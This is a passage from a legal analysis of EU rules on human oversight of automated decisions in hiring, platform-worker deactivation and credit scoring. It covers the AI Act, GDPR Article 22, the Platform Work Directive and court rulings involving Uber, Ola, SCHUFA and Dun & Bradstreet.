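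Overseers may also have to judge whether a ranking is fair, often without an agreed measure. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider promises that the tool will select each group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 500 women and 500 men applied to the retailer and the tool shortlists 17 women and 23 men. The women's rate is 3.4 per cent and the men's 4.6 per cent, a ratio of 74 per cent, so the tool has missed the provider's target. But the overseer is not bound by that target, whether the tool meets it or misses it. The relevant standard is EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds, so a shortlist that met the target could still be discriminatory.

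Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, studied recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The provider that assembles such a system may be unable to get enough technical detail about the model, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. In that case, the retailer's overseer could not easily find out why the hospital kitchen counted for so little.

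### What the employer must do under Article 26

The wording of Article 26 doesn't distinguish between the three modes, but the same duty can mean very different work in each.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the system's instructions for use. This duty still applies when an employer changes modes. If the instructions say that a recruiter must review each rejection, the retailer breaches Article 26(1) by sending 800 rejections automatically, whether or not it has also made a substantial modification and become a provider. The instructions can also restrict the human-in-the-loop mode, for instance by requiring recruiters to read a sample of files from outside the shortlist.

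The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources for this. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who this person is. That is true of job titles, but the four criteria rule out some arrangements.

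In advisory mode, the obvious problem is time. If the retailer gives one recruiter a single day to review 1,000 files, the recruiter has less than half a minute for each, and the retailer would struggle to call that the necessary support. In human-in-the-loop mode, the weak point is more likely to be authority. If a junior recruiter needs a manager's permission to replace a name on the shortlist but not to approve the list, the recruiter has a reason to approve it. In automated mode, someone who can override the tool has to be on duty when the rejections go out. If only the head of recruitment can do this and she leaves at four on a Friday, the override is of little use for rejections sent at six.

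**Input data.** Article 26(4) requires the deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The retailer writes the job description and designs the application form, but it does not control what applicants write. If the description asks for "warehouse experience" when the job needs experience of leading shifts, the tool will compare every applicant with the wrong text. This mistake is the same in all three modes, but in advisory mode a recruiter who reads the kitchen supervisor's file might notice it.

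**Monitoring and suspension.** The retailer must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. A ranking that systematically marks people down for parental leave could therefore be a serious incident.

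The modes differ in how easily the retailer would discover this. In advisory mode, recruiters produce evidence whenever they disagree with the tool by inviting someone with a low score. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, so that patterns of disagreement lead to changes in monitoring, training or the model. In automated mode, nobody reads the rejected files, so no one disagrees with the tool about them. The retailer would have to create the evidence, for example by having a recruiter read a random 50 of the 800 rejected files, which takes a little over four hours at five minutes each. The tool's logs would help, but the retailer couldn't tell from a log of scores that a score was wrong.

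Suspending the tool is also more disruptive when it does more of the work. A retailer in advisory mode can switch off the scores and keep reading applications, but in either of the other modes, the retailer may suddenly have 83 hours of reading and no recruiters free to do it.

**Notice to workers.** Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it (Article 26(7)). A warehouse worker who applies for promotion to shift leader is an affected worker. Outside applicants do not yet work for the retailer, so the wording of Article 26(7) does not fit them well. It is less clear whether the retailer must tell the works council about a tool that ranks only outsiders. National law may require it, and Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers.

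**Notice to applicants.** Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. The retailer therefore has to inform all 1,000 applicants in every mode, including the 40 it invites. Article 26(11) sets no deadline and does not require the retailer to describe the tool's role in the decision. A sentence on the application form seems enough to meet this duty, although data protection law and Article 86 can require more.

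### AI literacy and fines

The AI literacy duty in Article 4, softened in July 2026, covers staff and anyone else who operates the system on the employer's behalf, such as an agency recruiter. Employers must also consider the people on whom they will use the system. According to recital 8 of the EU's amending regulation, the earlier version did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened small companies.

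The softer wording has a limited effect on the retailer. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so the retailer still cannot assign someone who doesn't understand the scores to oversee the ranking tool.

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, when deployers breach their duties under Article 26. It does not cover Article 4, so any penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends on national rules, which may also provide for warnings and non-monetary measures.

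For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. In July 2026, the European Union extended this rule to small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up. With a turnover of €120 million, the retailer would face a ceiling of €3.6 million (3 per cent of turnover) if it counts as a small mid-cap, or €15 million if it is too large for that category.

An authority that wanted to fine the retailer for rubber-stamping would have to prove it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be difficult, because a single decision rarely shows that a bias influenced it, and re-running a selection as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They think expert evidence about working conditions, including the time stamps of decisions, is more practical. Time stamps showing a thousand approvals in five and a half hours would be hard for the retailer to explain.

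### Does the Act forbid AI to make the final hiring decision?

*EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (The Brussels Times, 28 August 2026) reported that the Act will not allow an AI system to make a final hiring decision without a qualified human involved. It attributed the claim to the European Commission, but the claim came from *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (EURES, 27 August 2026), an article by the EU's network of employment services that carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's view. The EURES article names no provision that contains such a ban. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of employers' duties, although legislators had postponed that date in July.

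If the claim is right, the retailer's automated mode is illegal under the Act, no matter how good its override is. Whether the claim is right depends mostly on Article 14.

#### The case that the Act permits it

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 do not require a person to approve an output before it takes effect. They require that people "can" oversee the system and that overseers are able, among other things, to "reverse" an output, which makes most sense if the output has already taken effect. Oversight must also be commensurate with the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that some systems will have more autonomy than others. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes overseers who decide "if, when and how to intervene".

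The legislators evidently knew how to require a person's involvement before a decision takes effect, but they included no such requirement for hiring. Article 14(5) sets one for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act or decide on the basis of a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 26(10), police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a biometric search of recorded material.

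Article 26(11) supports the same reading, since it requires notice from deployers whose systems "make decisions" as well as from those whose systems assist in making them. The examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines also support it, but they are weaker evidence because the guidelines deal with classification and leave open whether other laws forbid a particular use. In one example, a retail and logistics company's scheduling system ranks workers and allocates their shifts automatically. The Commission calls the system high-risk without suggesting that anyone must approve each shift.

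#### The case that it requires a person

The opposing reading relies on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). Oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, and overseers must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". If 800 rejections go out within a minute of the ranking, nobody can consider the kitchen supervisor's situation before she is rejected. A recruiter could reverse her rejection a week later, but the 40 interview places may be gone by then. On this view, when hiring at volume, a person must be involved before the rejections are sent.

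Supporters of this reading can also point to Article 14(5), which applies the two-person check "in addition" to the other oversight measures, and to recital 73, which calls it an "enhanced" requirement. This wording could mean that the ordinary requirement is already one person and that biometric matching needs a second. Punzi and colleagues seem to assume something similar, since in their model of recruitment, human resources staff make the final decision to ensure accountability and regulatory compliance.

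The first reading fits the text better. "In addition" makes just as much sense if the ordinary requirement is the general ability to intervene that the preceding paragraph describes. But the argument about timing does count against some forms of automation. An override that nobody can use before the interview places are filled is hardly effective oversight. The retailer would have a much better case if it held the rejections for two days and had a trained recruiter read a sample and the borderline files, although each letter would still go out without anyone's approval.

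#### An overseer rather than an approver

Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the sense of Article 14 is a different job from approving cases. An overseer watches a process from outside, is prepared to intervene, and need not take part in every decision. A recruiter who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process. The same person may hold both jobs, but someone who runs a process is badly placed to check it and may be subject to automation bias and conflicts of interest.

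Even in the modes that look safest, the retailer therefore can't assume that it has assigned human oversight under Article 26(2), because recruiters who read 1,000 files or approve a shortlist are doing their ordinary work. Baum and Laux suggest adding a layer of oversight. At the retailer, someone who does not select candidates could review the pattern of scores, overrides and rejections across the whole round. That person could find that the tool undervalues experience outside warehouses, which a recruiter reading one file at a time might never see.

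A monthly audit can improve the next round of hiring but comes too late to help the 800 people already rejected. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish reviews that can still change the current decision from those that can only change later ones. Article 14(4)(d) refers to the ability to override or reverse an output in a particular situation, so a monthly audit alone would probably not satisfy it.

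Baum and Laux's account does not fit all of Article 14. The two people who must confirm a biometric match are approvers by Baum and Laux's test, since nothing may happen without them, but the Act treats their work as human oversight. Baum and Laux also say they do not set out to interpret the Act's terms. Their argument is best read as a reason why approval isn't enough for oversight, rather than as proof that approval can never be part of it.

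#### Where the ban in the press probably comes from

EURES's claim is closer to GDPR Article 22, for which the regulation's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. But the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines accept, under the exception for contracts, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need fully automated means to sift out irrelevant ones. The retailer would find it much harder to show that automatic rejection was necessary, because it has only 1,000 applications, which two recruiters could read properly in about a week.

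Good oversight under the AI Act would not remove this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and the people responsible know about automation bias. The retailer could have a well-trained overseer, a working stop button and a two-day hold, and still have no lawful ground for automatically rejecting the kitchen supervisor.

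The European Union's amending regulation provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 of the AI Act. The guidelines could clarify whether holding a batch of rejections for two days counts as effective oversight or whether someone has to read the files.

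## The Uber and Ola rulings: human review of automated dismissals

Human review of a dismissal, like a recruiter's approval of a rejection, does not settle whether the decision was solely automated. The best-known cases come from Amsterdam, where drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola challenged decisions that had closed their accounts or reduced their pay. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings, mostly in the drivers' favour. Uber had argued that its staff checked accusations of fraud before it closed an account, but the court was not convinced that these checks were meaningful.

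### What Uber said its staff did

Uber told four drivers by message that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, only one message described what the driver had supposedly done, and Uber told all four that the decision was final. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that Uber did not contact the drivers personally or hear their side.

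De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes how Uber said it handled suspected fraud. Software detected possible fraud, and a specialised team investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. By that description, the process was human-in-the-loop, with two approvals instead of one. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and found the human involvement meaningful.

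The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to WageIndicator, it found that Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków team was much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the block permanent. WageIndicator's closing paragraph gives the opposite outcome, which conflicts with the reasoning it reports and with a later ruling on the same drivers.

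Uber lost because it could describe a procedure but not show what the procedure had achieved. The court did not find that the staff in Kraków had done nothing.

In 2021 the District Court found that Ola had made a fully automated decision when its system deducted money for rides it treated as invalid. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to have the logic of such a decision explained. On appeal, the drivers also asked about the score Ola used to estimate the probability of fraud, and about Uber's systems for setting fares and matching drivers with passengers.

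### What the court ordered

The rulings entitled the drivers to information but did not restore their accounts. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Whether Uber owed the drivers an explanation therefore depended on the quality of the human review in Kraków.

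Where the right applied, the companies had to disclose the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court ruled that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since they could disclose part of the information. It granted most of the requests but refused one driver's request.

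Metikoš criticises the court's narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. His objection is persuasive because, under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a competent reviewer improves the decision but no longer has to explain the algorithm under Article 15.

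### Later proceedings against Uber

Uber did not comply with the order for two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal. On 5 October 2023 the District Court held that it owed them €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more information about the human review but none about the automated part of the decision. Uber again argued that the dismissals were not automated, and the judge rejected this.

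A complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers led to a much larger case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, partly for failing to inform drivers properly and partly for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

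Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension, but a later review does not make the original decision less automated, and a suspended driver earns nothing through the app in the meantime. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and has appealed against the fine, but no court has yet given a final judgment.

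A collective action now targets pay as well. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, Stichting WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its system sets a driver's fare or allocates a ride. The foundation relies on a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Uber could have a person examine each dismissal but could hardly do the same for each fare, so if the claim succeeds, it would probably need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) for its pricing.

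### Five tests of meaningful involvement

Neither the GDPR nor the rulings contain a checklist for human review. The most authoritative guidance is still the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities then cooperated. They rule out token involvement and warn controllers against "fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, and published final guidance that July. Together with the rulings, these documents support five tests.

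The reviewer needs *authority* to change the outcome and must be able to use it in practice. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, an intermediary handles insurance claims and instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors can formally overrule the algorithm, but doing so regularly would put them in conflict with their employer.

*Competence* includes knowing enough about the system to disagree with it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may give way because a number looks easier to defend than an impression. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations told the authority that certain algorithms are virtually impossible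 to follow. Training reviewers is of limited help with such systems.

The relevant *information* may include facts that were missing from the algorithm's data. In an example from the Dutch draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's data can catch a misplaced comma in an amount of money, but can't find out about the appointment.

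The reviewer also needs time. The draft treats workload and timing as separate parts of the process, and a review can fail on either. For example, having twenty minutes per file is of little use if the account has already been closed for a week.

The last test is *evidence that outcomes change*, and it comes most directly from the Court of Appeal's complaint about missing examples and figures. The EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions' own data processing, gives a reason for the test in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): adding a person to a process is not in itself a safeguard.

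A low rate of reversals can also mean that the software is accurate, so the number of cases reviewed matters. Suppose 3 in 100 of the software's accusations are wrong and a careful reviewer catches every mistake. The chance that this reviewer confirms 20 accusations in a row is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. For 200 in a row, it is about 0.2 per cent. A run of 20 confirmations is therefore very weak evidence that a reviewer is missing mistakes, but a run of 200 suggests it, unless the software is much more accurate than assumed.

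### The tests applied to one deactivation

Suppose roadworks close a Lisbon driver's usual route to the airport, so she takes detours. The platform's software finds that 14 of her trips in March were on average 30 per cent longer than the shortest routes, flags her for possible fare inflation, and immediately blocks her account. Two employees in another country then see the routes, a fraud score of 91 out of 100, and a protocol that recommends deactivation above 90. Each presses "confirm" after three minutes, and the platform closes her account for good.

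No person took part in the first of the platform's two decisions, the temporary block, so the platform needs an Article 22 exception if the block significantly affects her. The Dutch authority's decision on Uber suggests that losing access to work, even temporarily, can be a significant effect.

The permanent closure is harder to classify because two people approved it. They had formal authority, although the protocol gave them a reason not to use it, and they may have known a lot about fraud. But neither knew about the roadworks or asked the driver for an explanation, and three minutes was too short for a call. The second reviewer added little protection because both reviewers worked from the same incomplete file. If the team had also confirmed all the previous 200 accusations of this kind, the platform would find it hard to show that the review was more than symbolic.

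Phoning the driver before closing the account would solve much of this problem. The reviewers would learn the missing fact, and a record of such calls would provide the examples that the Court of Appeal looked for. Not every case needs a call, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says only that contact may sometimes be necessary. It also notes that a request for more information can burden the person concerned.

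### Dismissal software under the AI Act

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to make decisions affecting promotion, termination or the terms of a working relationship. It also covers systems that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. Under Recital 57, working relationships include those of people who provide services through platforms, so a platform cannot avoid point 4(b) by calling its drivers self-employed.

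Annex III makes an exception for fraud detection in its credit entry but not in its employment entry. Software that checks drivers' trips for suspicious detours monitors their behaviour, so it is high-risk whoever makes the final decision. It also profiles the drivers, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemption.

Under paragraph 258 of the Commission's draft guidelines, software that only recommends can still "make decisions", because a person's formal decision counts as the system's if the person relies significantly on its output. This matters most for tools that neither monitor nor evaluate anyone. For example, a tool might recommend redundancies based only on job category and length of service. If managers are meant to follow its list, the tool falls under point 4(b) on the Commission's reading, even though a manager signs each letter.

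Reliance on the output therefore matters under both the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, although under the AI Act the provider has to anticipate it. But classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that a person must make the decision. On the better reading of Article 14, the AI Act would let a platform deactivate the Lisbon driver's account automatically, as long as trained people could intervene effectively.

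### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, removes that option for digital labour platforms. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers the self-employed as well as employees, and applies even to the temporary block in the Lisbon example.

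The directive also aims to prevent human review from being merely nominal. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

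Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation of decisions that a system took *or supported*. A platform that adds a human reviewer must therefore still explain the decision, which closes the gap Metikoš found in the Amsterdam rulings.

| | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person decide on a dismissal? | Yes, unless an Article 22 exception applies | No, but people must be able to oversee the system effectively | Yes |
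| Explanation | The logic of solely automated decisions, on the Amsterdam court's reading | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, under Article 86 | Written reasons no later than the day an account decision takes effect |
| Review on request | Human intervention, where the decision relied on a contract or consent | No individual right | A reasoned written reply within two weeks |

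The directive does not specify how much thought a human decision requires. A platform could still have an employee press "confirm" after three minutes. A court would then have to decide whether a human had really taken the decision, and the five tests would be a sensible starting point.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In early December it was still unclear how many of the 27 had done so. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and its upper house was still asking the government for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, a law firm's guide written before the deadline, reported that Hungary had taken no steps. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so drivers in a state without a national law have to rely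 mainly on the GDPR.

### Objections about cost and fraud

Platforms automate decisions partly to save money, but judging by Uber's own figures, human review of its deactivations for low ratings would have cost little. In arguing that the fine was disproportionate, the company said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for that reason in 2021. At an hour per driver, one employee could have properly reviewed all of them in a little over three weeks.

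Fraud is a better argument for automation, because there may be many more alerts and a dishonest driver can continue until someone reviews the case. A few hours' delay does limited damage when a driver inflates fares, because the platform can refund the passengers. It could also withhold the disputed payments while it investigates, though it would have to give reasons if it then refused to pay. Delay is more dangerous when the alert suggests that a stranger is using a driver's account to pick up passengers. Article 10(5) has no exception for urgency, so a platform that wants to block such an account at night needs someone on duty.

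Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Uber can easily afford that, but it could be a serious expense for a local platform with 300 drivers. The directive's supporters can answer that a small platform will have few alerts and could share an on-call service with others, as long as the people on call have the training and authority to refuse a suspension.

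Companies also worry that fraudsters will learn to avoid detection if they know the criteria. The Court of Appeal's order partly addresses this concern, since weights at an aggregate level need not reveal the exact threshold for an alert. The Lisbon driver could learn that long routes counted heavily against her, and reply that the road was closed, without learning how long a detour must be to trigger an alert.

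## The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings: credit scores as decisions

Uber ran both the fraud software and the team that reviewed its alerts, but in consumer lending one firm often calculates a score and another decides whether to lend. Each can then say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

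### How a score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by assigning each person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. OQ asked to see her data and to have some allegedly incorrect entries erased. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

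On that account, SCHUFA's scoring was purely advisory. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU tested the scoring against the three conditions in Article 22(1) of the GDPR.

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question before the Court described it as automated.
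- **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

The loan officer matters only to the third condition. The decision in question is the score, and no person helped to calculate it, so a careful officer can give it less weight but can't make it any less automated.

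The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If scoring were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision, and the applicant could not demand that it explain the logic behind her score. She could not get an explanation from the bank either, because a bank generally does not have that information.

It is reasonable to hold the agency responsible when lenders act on its scores, because it chose the data, built the model and sells the scores for that purpose. It is still odd that a calculation can become a decision because of what another firm later does with it. The Court could have left the whole duty with the lender and expected it to obtain the explanation from the agency.

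### Which firm carries the duty

When a lender draws strongly on a score, the credit agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The CJEU called Article 22(1) "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it, so the agency cannot wait for a complaint before looking for an exception.

None of the three exceptions suits a credit agency well. The agency usually has no contract with the applicant, although it could argue that her proposed contract with the bank is enough, since the text refers to a contract with "a data controller". It could rely on explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone who needs a loan may have little choice. The third exception is authorisation by law, and the German court thought only paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. It doubted that this provision was compatible with EU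 law, partly because it regulates how scores are used and not how they are calculated.

The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. If paragraph 31 did not comply with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and breaching the prohibition. A national law that authorises scoring must also provide safeguards, including human intervention and the right to challenge the decision. It cannot fix in advance the balance between the agency's interests and the applicant's.

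The lender still has its own obligations after the ruling. If its officers confirm refusals without considering the files, those refusals do not meet the tests of human review discussed above and also count as solely automated decisions. The agency and the lender then each need an exception.

The law is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself, like the bank that put the car buyer's default risk at 11 per cent. The Court's ruling covers scores that a credit agency sends to a third party, and the gap in protection largely disappears if the bank holds the model. This uncertainty usually makes little difference, because a bank whose officers follow the score automatically is already making solely automated decisions. It matters if the officers read every file properly and still agree with the score 97 per cent of the time because the model is good. The score could still be an automated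 decision if the broad meaning of "decision" applies inside a single firm, but otherwise the careful review takes the bank outside Article 22.

Unlike SCHUFA, a software company that calculates scores only on a bank's instructions would normally be the bank's *processor* under data protection law, meaning that it handles data on the bank's behalf. The duties under Article 22 would stay with the bank.

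### Two lenders that buy the same score

The Court did not say what percentage of refusals shows that a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Two hypothetical lenders show how hard this can be to judge.

The first receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with a low agency score, and refuses 190 of those 200 (95 per cent). This looks like the practice in the SCHUFA case. The ten exceptions would probably not change the result for the agency, since "almost all" allows a few.

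But the percentage doesn't by itself show that low scores caused the refusals. If the lender also refuses 90 per cent of high scorers, it is just very selective. Even if it accepts most high scorers, it may be refusing the low scorers for another reason. Perhaps the ten it accepted were the only ones who earned enough to repay.

A better test compares applicants who differ only in their scores. Suppose 40 of the 200 low scorers had incomes and debts that would normally qualify them, and the lender refused 34 of these (85 per cent). If it refused only 6 per cent of equally qualified people with high scores, the agency's score is evidently causing the refusals. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice did not need such a comparison because it relied on the German court's findings of fact.

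The second lender treats the agency's score as one factor of six. It gives up to ten points each for income, outgoings, existing debts, time in the current job, history with the bank, and the agency's score, and it lends to anyone with at least 36 points out of 60. The effect of the score depends on the applicant:

| Points from the other five factors | With 2 points for the score | With 8 points for the score |
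|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17: refused | 23: refused |
| 30 | 32: refused | 38: accepted |
| 45 | 47: accepted | 53: accepted |

For the applicant with 30 points, the agency's score decides the outcome. It can do so only for people with 26 to 35 points from the other factors. The Court referred to a score that "plays a determining role in the granting of credit" and looked at the bank's usual practice, so the second lender probably does not draw strongly on the score. The applicant in the middle row would then lose the protection even though she was refused the loan because of her score. However, an agency could hardly know in advance which applicants will fall in the 26 to 35 range.

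The second lender still has its own duties. If software adds up the points and sends the refusals, the lender makes solely automated decisions, however many factors it uses. If the lender adds a rule that anyone with fewer than three points for the agency's score is refused, the score becomes decisive for those applicants, as it is at the first lender.

If both lenders bought the same woman's score, the Court's reasoning would make the calculation an automated decision only for the first lender. An agency could ask each customer how it uses scores and check the answers, or treat every score as a decision. The second option requires more safeguards but does not depend on customers' answers.

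### What an explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK after an automated assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not sufficiently explained its assessment. The firm had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

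The court's decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK went to court again. The Viennese judge found clear signs that the firm's information was wrong, because it gave CK a very good credit standing while the actual assessment had led to her being refused a €10 contract.

An expert appointed by that judge listed what the firm should disclose: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own score, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer.

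The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives a person whose credit is scored the right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let them see which of their personal data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. A firm also cannot refuse on the ground that its model is too complicated to explain.

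For profiling of this kind, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank in the car-loan example could write: "We used your income, your debts and your payment history. Your estimated risk of default was 11 per cent, and our limit is 8 per cent. Without the two late payments in 2025, the estimate would have been 7 per cent." The applicant might know that one of those payments was late because of her bank's mistake. She could then contest the refusal, and the court considers enabling this to be the main purpose of the explanation.

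Such an explanation can be true and still leave out something important. Suppose her postcode also added three percentage points. The bank would have to include the postcode among the data it used, but it might prefer to use the late payments as its example because they sound more reasonable. To prevent this, a supervisory authority could ask the bank for the changes that would have affected the result most, whether or not the applicant controls them.

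The word "actually" gives some protection against false explanations. If a firm tells a person one result and sends its customer another, it must explain how it reached the result it sent. CK can also use her general right of access to obtain the credit profile that the phone operator received.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally excluded access to personal data if disclosure would reveal a business or trade secret.

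The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

A firm no longer decides alone how much of its scoring model to disclose. If SCHUFA today refused to disclose its weights on grounds of secrecy, as it did to OQ, an authority or court would have to be able to examine them. Not every applicant would receive the model, though. An authority might read the full formula and conclude that three factors and one worked example are enough.

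The procedure may be too slow for most applicants. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the Luxembourg ruling, and her case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. The ruling is more likely to help applicants indirectly, if firms prepare usable explanations to avoid such disputes.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Both rulings depend on a solely automated decision, but Article 86 of the AI Act does not require one. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan officer who carefully considers a credit score before refusing a loan has still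 based her decision on the output.

The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to say, for example, that its system estimated the risk of default and that an officer then compared the estimate with the applicant's payslips. It would also have to give the main reasons for the refusal, including any that came from the officer.

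A right limited to fully automated decisions would not cover the many high-risk systems under the Act that are meant to assist people. It would also leave open the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam rulings.

It is unsettled how much an AI system's output must influence a decision for Article 86 to apply. Recital 171 of the Act describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, but Article 86 does not use that word. An applicant to the lender with six factors could rely on the article, while the lender could cite the recital and argue that the score contributed only a sixth of the points. The applicant has the better argument, because a recital helps to interpret a provision but cannot add a condition to it.

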